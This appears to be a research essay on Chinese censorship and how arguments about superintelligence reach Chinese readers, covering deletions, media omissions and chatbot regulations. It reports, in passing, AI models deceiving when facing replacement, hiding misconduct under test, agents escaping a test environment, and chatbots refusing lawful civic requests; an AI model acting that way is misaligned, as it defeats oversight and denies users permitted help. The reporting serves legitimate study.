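Shao's *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) accepts that much evidence supports the collective-action theory, but argues that the theory cannot explain every censorship decision. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) re-examine the 2013 findings in light of official consultations, in which the government sometimes invites the public to comment on a policy. If the government had asked for the criticism that censors left alone, their tolerance would reveal little about how they treat unsolicited criticism.

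Who is speaking also matters. Batke and Edelson cite a 2021 study by Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller, which found that platforms deciding which users to report to the authorities gave less weight to a post's subject than to its author's influence and the number of people reposting it. An obscure engineer may therefore be able to write things about AI that a celebrity cannot. In other work, Miller found that platforms sometimes ignored official instructions because lively arguments kept users on the site, so a post that survives does not necessarily have official approval.

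The age of the evidence is probably the bigger problem. King and colleagues collected their posts between 2011 and 2013, around the time Xi Jinping came to power, and the government has since repeatedly widened the range of speech it wants removed. I still expect censors to care more about organised protest than about a gloomy essay, but it would be rash to assume that they leave nearly all other criticism alone.

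### Deletions about AI

There are few documented cases of censors removing writing about AI. Besides the deleted articles about access to foreign AI tools and China as an "AI island", Yaqiu Wang reports that censors removed articles warning that heavy use of AI in the creative industries would lower the quality of work.

Wang mentions these articles in a single sentence, without titles, authors or dates, and does not say how they disappeared. An official may have objected to them, or a platform may have removed them on its own as a precaution. The claim is therefore weaker evidence than a deletion whose original text survives in an archive such as the one at China Digital Times.

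The articles about foreign tools and the "AI island" are complaints about isolation, which the firewall helps to cause. Chiu (2024) reported on GFWeb, a system that records when China blocks websites. Besides ChatGPT, the blocked sites include the AI search engine Perplexity and Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. Chinese users had used ChatGPT for homework and to mock pro-government figures. OpenAI also restricts access from China. But a writer who asks the government to let foreign AI tools in is asking it to censor less. King and colleagues found that criticism of censorship was one of the few things censors consistently deleted, so censors might have removed a similar article about foreign films.

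The warnings about creative work are harder to explain this way, since they neither attack the censors nor call for protest. If an official ordered their removal, that would suggest the state protects the reputation of AI itself. But one case without details is not enough to establish such a policy, especially since complaints about AI scams and lost jobs still circulate.

None of the articles on Wang's list dealt with loss of control or human extinction. Censors may have removed such articles without anyone recording it, but the known deletions give no reason to think that censors routinely remove them.

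### Lao Dongyan

The best-documented deletions concern the state's own use of AI. Lao Dongyan, a professor of criminal law at Tsinghua University, criticised plans for facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. In May 2022 she criticised the mass collection of data under the government's zero-COVID policy. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese censors delete post hitting out at mass, high-tech pandemic surveillance* reports that censors deleted her Weibo post on a Monday. By Wednesday she was posting again, asking the country's highest judicial authorities to pay attention to the privacy risks of big data.

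That September, shortly before the Party's national congress, all the posts disappeared from her Weibo account, which had more than 400,000 followers. Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that it was unclear how or why this had happened, so it should not count as confirmed censorship.

The clearest case began on 26 July 2024, when the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security proposed a national internet ID. The government would take over identity checks from internet companies and issue each person one ID for every platform. Wang (2024) reported for Freedom House that the proposal set off a public outcry. Lao objected that the system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. Weibo banned her account and that of Huang Yusheng, another Tsinghua professor who had spoken against the plan, and more than eight critical articles disappeared from the Chinese internet.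 State media also attacked Lao. She was posting on Weibo again by November 2025.

Several of the explanations above fit this case. Lao was criticising state power, had a large audience, and spoke while many others were angry about the same proposal. The case cannot show which of these led to the ban, and it did not involve superintelligence.

The state's record with facial recognition and personal data is still relevant to consent, because a reasonable person would want to know who would control a superintelligence and what they might do with it. That record is some of the best evidence available. Readers in China may be able to learn that an AI system could escape human control but find it much harder to read a sustained argument against giving their government more control through AI. Wang adds that such reprisals have made criticism like Lao's increasingly rare. Roberts calls this mechanism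 "fear", and it deters even people whose own posts have never been deleted.

### The campaigns against "negative emotions"

On 22 September 2025 the CAC began a two-month campaign against the malicious incitement of negative emotions. *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Shijie Wang, 2025) lists the campaign's four targets: extreme antagonism between groups, "promoting fear and anxiety", online hostility, and excessive pessimism. Read literally, the bans on promoting fear and on excessive pessimism could cover almost any warning about AI catastrophe.

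But the campaign's listed targets do not include AI, and the reporting on it is about other subjects. BBC's *China launches campaign to keep killjoys off the internet* describes a crackdown on claims that studying or hard work is useless. Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* also lists complaints about family life, bosses and the opposite sex as targets. State television gave "stay single and childless for peace of mind" as an example of comments that stirred up antagonism. Shortly before the campaign began, platforms banned several video bloggers who lived cheaply and avoided regular jobs, including one who often looked cheerful.

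The February 2026 campaign mentioned AI as a source of bad content. *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator would act against low-quality text mass-produced with AI and AI-edited cartoons with vulgar or violent scenes. A separate part of the campaign dealt with negative sentiments, and its examples were hostility between the sexes, "marriage fears" and "childbearing anxiety". An earlier campaign, which China Media Project dates to June 2025, also targeted deepfakes and cloned voices. Neither of the two campaigns against negative emotions is evidence that the CAC wanted to silence people who warn about advanced AI.

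They may still have made some of those people more careful. One of the first people penalised in the September campaign was Zhang Xuefeng, an education adviser with about 65 million followers, who often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find work. Reports differ on whether platforms banned Zhang's accounts or only stopped them from gaining followers, and officials gave no reason. Shijie Wang thinks the talk about jobs was the likely cause. The accounts returned to normal on 22 October. In the first livestream afterwards, Zhang told viewers that graduates in any subject could find satisfying jobs.

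A writer who planned to argue that AI would soon take those jobs could reasonably have taken this as a warning. Vague rules encourage that kind of guesswork. King and colleagues heard from people involved in censorship that the exact requirements were highly uncertain, and observed that it can be easier to keep people away from a fuzzy line than a clear one. Nobody knows how much writing about AI has been lost this way. Self-censorship leaves no deleted posts to count, so a short list of deletions is weak evidence that people are writing freely. The lack of a record doesn't show that many warnings were suppressed, either.

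### What happens when people get past the firewall

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, partly tested whether ending censorship would make the Chinese public better informed, using an experiment with university students in Beijing. The experiment ran from 2015 to 2017 and, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, involved 1,400 students. Chen and Yang gave a randomly chosen group a free tool for getting past the firewall for 18 months, while the rest kept using the censored internet. They also encouraged some of the students with the tool to visit blocked Western news sites over four months. They repeatedly surveyed the students about their knowledge and opinions, and recorded which foreign sites those with the tool visited.

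Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information. Students who also received encouragement did seek it out, and they continued after the encouragement ended. According to Lantern's summary of the results, they then spent only 3.4 minutes a week more on the main foreign news sites than students with access alone. But 23% of the newly exposed students then paid $4.50 a month to keep their access.

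Their opinions also changed. Access and encouragement together moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 56th in a ranking of all the students by their answers across everything Chen and Yang measured, according to Lantern. These students knew more about current events, were more pessimistic about China's economy, trusted the government's performance less and were more likely to plan to leave the country. Yang told the American Economic Association that censorship was not only a matter of supply and that "we need to tell people where to look."

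So unblocking foreign websites would probably not inform the Chinese public about superintelligence, at least not quickly, because most people would keep reading what they read before. This fits Roberts's account of friction, in which a small obstacle is enough because few people try hard to get past it. But a few months of encouragement did increase students' interest in foreign news, which suggests that they had not looked for it partly because they did not know what they were missing.

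The experiment also suggests that a few keen readers in China may not be enough to keep the public informed, even if they alert others. Chen and Yang found that students passed on what they had learned, but only to a small extent. In a simple model that combined this limited sharing with the low demand for uncensored information, censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained access to the uncensored internet.

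Chen and Yang's findings may not apply more widely. Their subjects were university students in Beijing, and the news they read was foreign. Sharing it could also be difficult or risky because China still censored its domestic platforms. If the government stopped deleting domestic posts, people would come across opposing arguments in Chinese, on the sites they already used, without having to look for them. The experiment did not test that change, which might have much larger effects.

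Researchers could test how Chinese citizens respond to the arguments about superintelligence by using Chen and Yang's design, with a randomly chosen control group and a second survey a year later.

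## Which arguments about AI catastrophe reach Chinese readers

The students in Chen and Yang's study kept to the sites they already used when not encouraged to look elsewhere. If most people in China do the same, what they learn about superintelligence depends mostly on what appears on those sites in Chinese. The sites carry quite a lot on the subject, including forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity.

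Some arguments about AI catastrophe concern technical risks, meaning what an AI system might do regardless of who built it. It might pursue the wrong goals, deceive its developers or escape their control. Other arguments concern the Chinese state, including who in China would control such a system, what risks the government would take to get it first, and what officials might do with it. A Chinese article can explain the technical risks thoroughly without mentioning the Chinese state.

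### Four Western essays in Chinese

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines how mainland Chinese media covered four essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, urges the United States to stay ahead with an AI version of the Manhattan Project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in "Superintelligence Strategy" that rival states may deter one another from building superintelligence. "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which the United States and China race to build it. "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the main dangers of powerful AI and how to defend against them.

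Duff, a British diplomat who did the research on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, analysed 61 Chinese sources. Six were about "Superintelligence Strategy", 13 about "Situational Awareness", and more than 20 each about "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology". Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Duff puts the likely readership at over a million for "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. A million readers is a large audience for a long essay about AI risk, but only about one in 1,400 people in China.

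Commercial outlets published most of the coverage. Sina Finance and other large financial and technology sites covered all four essays, and Duff thought the best articles came from WeChat accounts that specialise in AI, such as AI Era, which has millions of followers. State-affiliated outlets published little. The Paper, a state-owned news site, carried pieces on "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology", and a state-backed think tank discussed "Superintelligence Strategy".

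The coverage was mostly respectful. About 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described, and few treated it as foreign propaganda. AI Era summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers in the back of a car who are still discussing where to eat after the front has gone over a cliff.

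### What the translators left out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four essays, but only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18%, or about four articles, for "The Adolescence of Technology".

Some writers removed references to the Communist Party more deliberately. Amodei warns in the essay that the Party has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". One Chinese summary mentioned only the general danger that somebody might misuse AI to seize power. A headhunting firm published a translation that replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial news provider, translated nearly the whole essay, including Amodei's general account of how authoritarian governments could abuse AI, but dropped the paragraph that singled out the Party.

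The Wall Street News translation is better evidence of deliberate cutting than the 43% figure, because a translator who keeps almost every paragraph must have had some reason to drop that one. Anyone who summarises a long essay in a page has to leave out most of it, and may find other parts more interesting. Duff did not compare the Chinese articles with short English summaries, some of which presumably leave out China too, so we don't know how much of the gap is peculiar to China.

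The study has other limits. Duff could analyse only articles that were still online, so the sample excludes any that censors had deleted. The figures count views, and one person who followed the subject closely could account for several. People who read technology accounts on WeChat also probably know far more about AI than the average citizen.

### The first days of "AI 2027"

An earlier study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, examined how Chinese writers treated the scenario in the first few days after its publication on 3 April 2025. The researchers searched news sites, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used an AI research tool to find items they had missed. They then analysed nine in detail.

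The most prominent was an article by AI Era, which appeared on WeChat within a day and then on Sina Finance and The Paper. Its headline said that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and reduce humans to background characters in a video game. Its timeline of the scenario ran from late 2025 to December 2027, with every reference to China removed. The article ended with critics who thought the forecast unscientific. It also reported that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70%.

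Fuller accounts mostly had small audiences. A post with 24 views on a site for programmers covered the race, the theft of an American AI model and even Taiwan, under a title that called the scenario science fiction. One blogger discussed China's part in the story at length but called the country "East Big", a light disguise that Chinese internet users would recognise. The researchers suspected that this blogger lived abroad. A video walkthrough with 105 views kept most of the early episodes involving China but skipped the protests against the Chinese government near the end.

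The technical arguments were sometimes cut too. Another video used 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. It left out the discussion of a race with China and the section on misalignment, the failure to give AI the goals its developers intended. The person who posted it may just have wanted a shorter video.

The big exception was a discussion on Zhihu, which had more than 155,000 views within days. Users argued openly about the race and American restrictions on chip sales. Many thought the scenario was biased against China, and some suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A few wanted their own government to take a harder line with the United States. Others criticised the technical assumptions, and some took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. Many users appear to have read the English original, which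 they could open without a VPN.

The site was not blocked, which is surprising because the Communist Party loses power in one of the scenario's endings. The researchers suggest that censors ignored it because few people were reading about it and it had little potential to prompt collective action. Chinese readers who suspected that an article had left something out could check the site, if they read English or used a translation tool. This is close to what O'Neill asks for, but readers must first suspect an omission, and AI Era's timeline gave them no sign of one.

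Nine items from a few days in April 2025 cannot show how Chinese media generally treat the subject, and the researchers warned against reading too much into the AI Era article. But a year later, Duff found the same kinds of omission in a larger sample covering three other essays.

### Who made the cuts

Self-censorship is the most likely explanation, according to both studies. Duff points out that the original essays were freely available and that some Chinese writers discussed China's role directly, both unlikely if the authorities had ordered its removal.

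The differences between the changes also support this view. A deletion order usually requires every platform to remove the same thing. Here, one writer dropped China, another kept the race but softened the names, and a third called the whole story fiction. These look like individual guesses about what was safe. Some changes may have been meant to avoid keyword filters. "Large state entities" would get past a filter that blocked "CCP", though nobody has shown that this was the translator's reason.

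Neither study interviewed the writers or editors, so the explanation remains an inference. Self-censorship would not rule out state involvement, since writers know that others have lost their accounts.

### Zeng Yi in *People's Daily*

The strongest evidence that technical risk arguments can circulate in China is an interview about superintelligence that the Party newspaper *People's Daily* printed on 9 January 2026, in which its commentator Peng Fei questioned Zeng Yi. *China Daily* published English excerpts a month later, but the Chinese text, Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026) ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), includes more of the reasons to worry.

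In the Chinese version, Zeng cites research in which current language models used deception when they faced replacement, and hid their misconduct when they recognised a test. Zeng asks what a superintelligence might do if today's models already behave this way, and fears that it would learn bad behaviour from the vast record of human wrongdoing online. Peng raises the common objection that societies have always adapted to new technologies in the end. Zeng replies that superintelligence, unlike earlier technologies, would not be a tool, because it might think independently and surpass human intelligence.

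China Daily kept Zeng's conclusion that it is "better to slow down a bit" than to chase quick success and lead humanity into an irreversible danger. Zeng makes the same point in the Chinese original. The Party's newspaper was willing to print an argument for slowing the development of superintelligence, on grounds that many signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence would accept.

They did not, however, tell readers what the Statement demands. Peng introduces it as a call, signed by many scientists and well-known political and business figures, to *zanhuan* (put off) the development of superintelligence. The Chinese text mentions neither of the Statement's conditions, so a reader would not learn that one of them was public buy-in. The note above the English excerpts mentions a temporary "prohibition" but also leaves out the conditions.

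The omission may be innocent, since Peng had one sentence to introduce the Statement and the interview was about safety. But the conditions are short enough that The Decoder's news report *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* quoted both in its opening sentence. Peng and Zeng also leave out the signatories' concern about civil liberties.

In the interview, Zeng also gives a different answer to the question of who should decide. Zeng calls for an effective international institution to coordinate AI governance, and describes sovereign states as the ones that make and carry out policy. Zeng says that advanced countries have a particular duty to prevent reckless development, and recommends China's governance proposals. Peng accuses "some developed countries" of developing AI at full speed, but nobody asks how fast China is developing it. Readers of the Party's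 newspaper could therefore find good reasons to fear superintelligence, but not the idea that developing it should wait for their agreement.

### Other warnings from inside China

Zeng has made similar arguments in the mainland press for years. In an interview with Shen (2023) for the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao*, Zeng defended signing an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. Zeng thought six months would be too short to prepare for the risks, and said AI might be a more urgent challenge than climate change.

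*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects statements made mostly in Chinese, on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches that were given to entirely Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, which is a good reason to doubt that China's scientists make such warnings mainly to reassure the outside world, as some foreigners suspect. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research, said in a 2022 speech that people had already lost control of machines when the machines were still rudimentary. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of AI, also signed the pause letter, but later argued for building stronger defences rather than slowing progress. The same survey cautions that prominent experts will generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines, though they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view.

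Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai discuss the subject at greater length in *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*. They present superintelligence (ASI) as an "existential" risk, by which they mean that it could transform the way humans exist as well as cause extinction. They think regulations that sort AI products into risk levels would miss this transformation. They propose a kind of contract between humans and machines, in which software would detect ethical conflicts, suspend them and refer them to people, so that humanity kept the final decision.

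They released the report in June 2026 for a forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with advisers from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and a national standards institute. A Chinese edition, Yang, Chen and colleagues' *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (2026), followed in July. The lead author, Yang Qingfeng, has also published a book on superintelligence with a mainland university press. In the book, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Yang argues that even an AI with the right values could bring down civilisation by carrying out human goals without limit. The announcement describes the Statement as a call for a pause, and again leaves out the conditions. But a footnote in the Fudan report links to the Statement's Chinese-language page, which presumably includes them.

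The report's abstract contains a promise to preserve "humanity's ultimate decision-making authority", without specifying which humans would have it. That omission matters a great deal to a citizen deciding whether to let a government build superintelligence, though it may not matter much in a book about the relationship between people and machines.

### The calls to slow down in late 2026

Technical warnings reached Chinese readers even faster in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Amodei called in an essay for AI companies to slow down so that safety work could catch up. The news site Guancha summarised the essay within three days in *三大CEO呼吁AI“降速” 安全与发展的平衡之道* (2026), including its warnings about loss of control, cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The article also reported the objection that a slowdown would help the leading companies and hold back those behind them.

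The state broadcaster ran a more hostile headline. He Yi's *“AI要减速”是美国人的阴谋，我们千万要警惕！* (2026) calls the proposed slowdown an American plot. Yet a reader who distrusted the headline could learn a lot from the article, which gives a fairly full history of the case for slowing down, from the 2023 pause letter to a July 2026 statement signed by more than 1,200 technology workers and researchers. It describes how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked another company's systems, and says that such incidents have turned AI safety from a future risk into a present problem.

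AI Era's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026), published on 1 December and carried by the news portal Ifeng, reported that OpenAI's leaders wanted to limit how intelligent AI systems could become. OpenAI had released its proposal the day before. A heading in the article stated that people could not control an AI that was too clever, even if it was completely obedient.

This later coverage also shows that Chinese media can discuss the race itself. When a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about American claims that China's strength in AI threatened the United States, the spokesman Guo Jiakun objected to "threat narratives" and malicious competition. The financial news agency Cailianshe published the exchange in *马斯克等人呼吁AI公司放缓前沿发展* (2026). Guancha reported Donald Trump's view that whoever won in AI would win everything. So Chinese readers can learn that the United States is racing and regards China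 as a rival. Articles in Chinese about whether China's own government is taking dangerous risks to win seem much harder to find.

### What a reader of the edited "AI 2027" would learn

The timeline in AI Era's article shows how much of an argument can survive such editing. The original scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and brings its AI under control. The table compares the scenario's main claims with the timeline that AI Era printed.

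| Claim in "AI 2027" | In the edited timeline? |
|---|---|
| AI takes over programming in early 2026 | Yes |
| AI replaces some jobs by late 2026 | Yes |
| AI learns to improve itself and overtakes human AI researchers during 2027 | Yes |
| By December 2027, humans have only months left to control their future | Yes |
| In one ending, AI kills humanity with a biological weapon | No, but the article gives Kokotajlo's 70% estimate |
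| China concentrates its AI research in a national effort | No |
| Chinese intelligence steals an American company's model | No |
| The race leads both countries to cut corners on safety despite warning signs | No |
| China's AI betrays its creators in secret talks with an American AI | No |
| In the other ending, a small American committee controls the superintelligence | No |
| In that ending, protests and a coup follow in China | No |

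The edited timeline keeps nearly the whole technical story, including how AI could speed up its own development and why people might then lose control. In the original, the fictional companies carry on after seeing the danger largely because each side fears the other. The edited version leaves out this reason, so a reader could easily conclude that the companies are careless or that nobody can stop the technology.

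One of the missing claims concerns the committee, which consists of OpenBrain's leaders and American officials. This claim has little to do with sensitivity about China, since a Chinese editor would have no obvious reason to protect these people. The timeline stops in 2027, before either ending has played out, so the committee may have been left out simply because the summary was short.

### Whether the missing parts matter

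The third premise of the argument about China was that dissenting arguments about the risks do not circulate freely there. Technical arguments about risk mostly do, at least among people who read about technology, but arguments about the Chinese state circulate much less freely. Support for superintelligence could still be informed if the arguments about the state would make no difference to a reasonable person, so each of them needs to be examined.

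A reader of the edited timeline would probably conclude that the danger ends once scientists can control AI. In the second ending of "AI 2027", scientists do control it, which gives a few officials and executives power over everyone else. "AI 2027" has them "thankfully" use that power well, which does not suggest that anyone should count on it. Someone might accept a superintelligence that scientists had proved controllable, but refuse one that only the Party leadership could control.

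Since the Statement leaves safety to scientists, the public's agreement contributes most on questions scientists cannot settle, such as who should have so much power and whether the benefits are worth it. Chinese readers are least likely to see criticism of their own government on these same questions.

Information about a race involving the reader's own state is material because it affects how far to trust official promises of safety. A government that fears losing has a reason to ignore a warning or to launch a system before testing is complete. This information is material even though it need not turn readers against superintelligence. Some would want to slow down, while others, like the more hawkish users on Zhihu, would want to speed up.

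Abuse by one's own government is the hardest case to judge, because the cuts removed less than they might have. Readers of the Wall Street News translation could still learn how an authoritarian government might use AI against its people, and many could infer that this applied to their own. But they would have learned from the missing paragraph that a well-informed person considered their government a leading example, and they could then have looked at the reasons. The treatment of Lao Dongyan's criticism of facial recognition and the internet ID suggests that they would also struggle to find those reasons in the work of Chinese critics.

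### The case for the edited versions

Someone could fairly argue that Chinese readers learn what matters most, because if superintelligence might kill everyone, who owns it is a minor detail. The American authors' views on China are also not neutral. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to dominate, and Amodei wants to limit China's access to chips. A Chinese editor might reasonably decide that readers want the forecast and don't need the foreign politics. Duff thinks this partly explains the omissions, and notes that "Superintelligence Strategy", which is mainly about deterrence between states, received the least coverage.

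People who refuse to accept any serious chance of human extinction can oppose superintelligence without knowing who would own it. But the Statement's condition is about support. People who support building superintelligence have either decided that the risk is small or expect scientists to remove it. For them, the remaining questions about power and trust could decide the matter.

Lack of interest is also a poor explanation for some of the cuts. It could explain why a short summary never mentions China, but it is unlikely to explain why someone would remove one paragraph from a nearly complete translation or replace "CCP" with a vaguer phrase. The Zhihu discussion also suggests that many Chinese readers are very interested in what foreigners write about China, even if only to disagree with it.

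The best argument for printing these passages is that Zhihu users who read the original debated it. They questioned its picture of China and its authors' motives, defended their country and argued with one another about the technology. If readers could also argue publicly about what their own government might do with superintelligence, many might still support building it, and their support would be much better informed.

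## Rules on what chatbots may say

A reader in China who suspects that an article about superintelligence has left something out can ask a chatbot, usually a domestic one. A frank answer could supply what the article omitted, including the parts about China, but since August 2023 the government has regulated what these chatbots may say.

### The Interim Measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values, the Communist Party's official list of twelve. The list includes patriotism and harmony, but also democracy and freedom as the Party understands them, so a company can tell little from it about which answers would break the rule.

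The same article also lists banned content. Chatbots may not incite people to subvert the state, overthrow the socialist system or break up the country. They may not endanger national security, harm the nation's image, undermine social stability or spread "fake and harmful information". The list also includes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity.

Most of these bans resemble those for social media, but the liability is different. Article 9 makes a chatbot company responsible as the producer of what its chatbot writes, whereas a platform such as Weibo mainly has to police what its users write. Because a chatbot composes each answer on request, nobody can review the answers in advance, and the company has to train the model to avoid forbidden ones. If a forbidden answer gets through, Article 14 requires the company to stop generating such content, remove it, correct the model through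 further training and report the matter to the authorities.

The Measures also require companies to make their chatbots more accurate and their training data more truthful and objective. They don't explain what a chatbot should do when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the CAC. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) reports that companies must do this before releasing a service to the public, and that 238 services completed the process in 2024. The CAC has also checked how chatbots already in use respond to politically sensitive questions. After a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and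 that other companies had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes from these rules when they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

The Measures are still called "interim" more than three years later, and the CAC was still using them in 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that the CAC listed another 72 services and 49 applications that May. Article 21 of the Measures takes its penalties partly from the Cybersecurity Law, so the heavier fines introduced by an amendment to that law in January 2026 presumably apply to chatbot companies too. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the amendment also added a general promise to strengthen the monitoring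 and assessment of AI risks. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the CAC and four other bodies published new rules on human-like AI companions in April 2026.

### How a company tests its chatbot

A national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), sets a pass mark for a chatbot's answers, which the Measures do not do. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. An appendix lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of the core socialist values, in nearly the same words as Article 4, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others concern business misconduct, harm to individuals, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

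The company starts with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, it checks a random sample, and it must not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It checks again after collecting the text, with the same limit. It then filters all the data using keywords, software that classifies text, or human reviewers. Finally, people check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, of which at least 98% must be acceptable.

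The keyword list must contain at least 10,000 entries, and the company must update it at least once a week. The standard sets a minimum number of entries for each political and discrimination risk, but these minimums total only 2,500, so the company has to decide for itself what most of the list should contain, much as social media platforms do.

Next, the company tests the model's answers. It writes three banks of questions, updates them at least monthly and draws a random sample from each.

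| Test | Smallest permitted bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions likely to produce risky content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the chatbot should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the chatbot should not refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

Once the service is running, the company must monitor what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden content. It must also employ staff who keep up with national policy.

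A company cannot pass the third test by making its chatbot refuse every question about Chinese politics. The questions the chatbot should not refuse must include at least 20 each on China's political system, beliefs, image, history and heroic martyrs. But the answers must also avoid harming the national image. The easiest way to meet both requirements is probably to train the chatbot to give favourable or vague answers. The standard does not require such answers, but it gives companies a reason to prefer deflection, where a chatbot replies but avoids the question, to open refusal.

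It is unclear how strictly companies follow the standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes it as "recommended" rather than mandatory, and the American researchers who published the English translation doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. Still, the standard was written to support the CAC's filing process, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has good reason to meet it.

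The standard's list of 31 risks does not include loss of control, and the standard doesn't forbid discussion of AI catastrophe. A company could fill all three banks without mentioning superintelligence, and a chatbot that explained why people might be unable to correct a superintelligent system would not obviously break any rule. But an answer about how the Chinese government might abuse such a system could count as harming the national image, and a petition against building one could count as undermining social stability. The standard also calls for answers to conform to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception", which is hard to apply to superintelligence because scientists disagree so much about it.

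### Refusals by country of origin

Pan and Xu asked nine language models, the systems that chatbots run on, 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Pan and Xu asked each model each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even when they did not refuse.

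Some answers were completely wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom the government imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers failed to convey the main facts, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But the rate for Baichuan and ChatGLM was about 8%, within the American models' range.

Pan and Xu found evidence that neither lower capability nor training on text that censors had already cleaned fully explains why the Chinese models refused more. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, which a general lack of ability would not explain. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as one would expect if censored Chinese text were partly responsible, but this difference was smaller than the one between Chinese and American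 models.

ChatGLM was the only Chinese model in the study released before the Measures took effect, and it refused least often. This suggests that the rules made a difference, but ChatGLM also originated at a university, which may have made its developers less cautious. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the chatbots people use now.

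### The same request in different countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, used newer models and compared each model's own responses to different requests. They wrote the requests as an imaginary ordinary citizen asking about 18 policies, such as a minimum wage or a voter ID rule. In half of the requests, the citizen wanted to organise other people, for example in a petition or strike, and in the other half only to research and write alone. Half of the requests supported the government's policy and half opposed it. All the activities were peaceful and lawful.

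Each request came in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and invented towns. Only the names of the places and the government changed. If a model answered one version and refused another, neither the activity itself nor the model's general caution could explain the difference.

In English, the four main Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy and 29% of those set in invented towns. Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined for Chinese cities and directed the user to official channels.

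The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, as the theory of collective-action potential predicts. They refused 24% of the requests to write something in support of the government, but 54% of the requests to organise people in support of it. When the requests opposed the government, they refused 42% of those for writing and 66% of those for organising. Organising a non-political event, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 percentage points, so a general reluctance to help with organising cannot explain the result.

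The 42% figure is high, given that these users wanted to criticise a policy on their own. King, Pan and Roberts found that censors mostly left this kind of speech alone on social media in 2011. The figure averages over all three settings, so the rate for China alone was presumably higher. The models don't seem to have mistaken criticism for organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly classified 95% of the solitary criticism as involving no mobilisation. The fourth sometimes refused to classify the requests.

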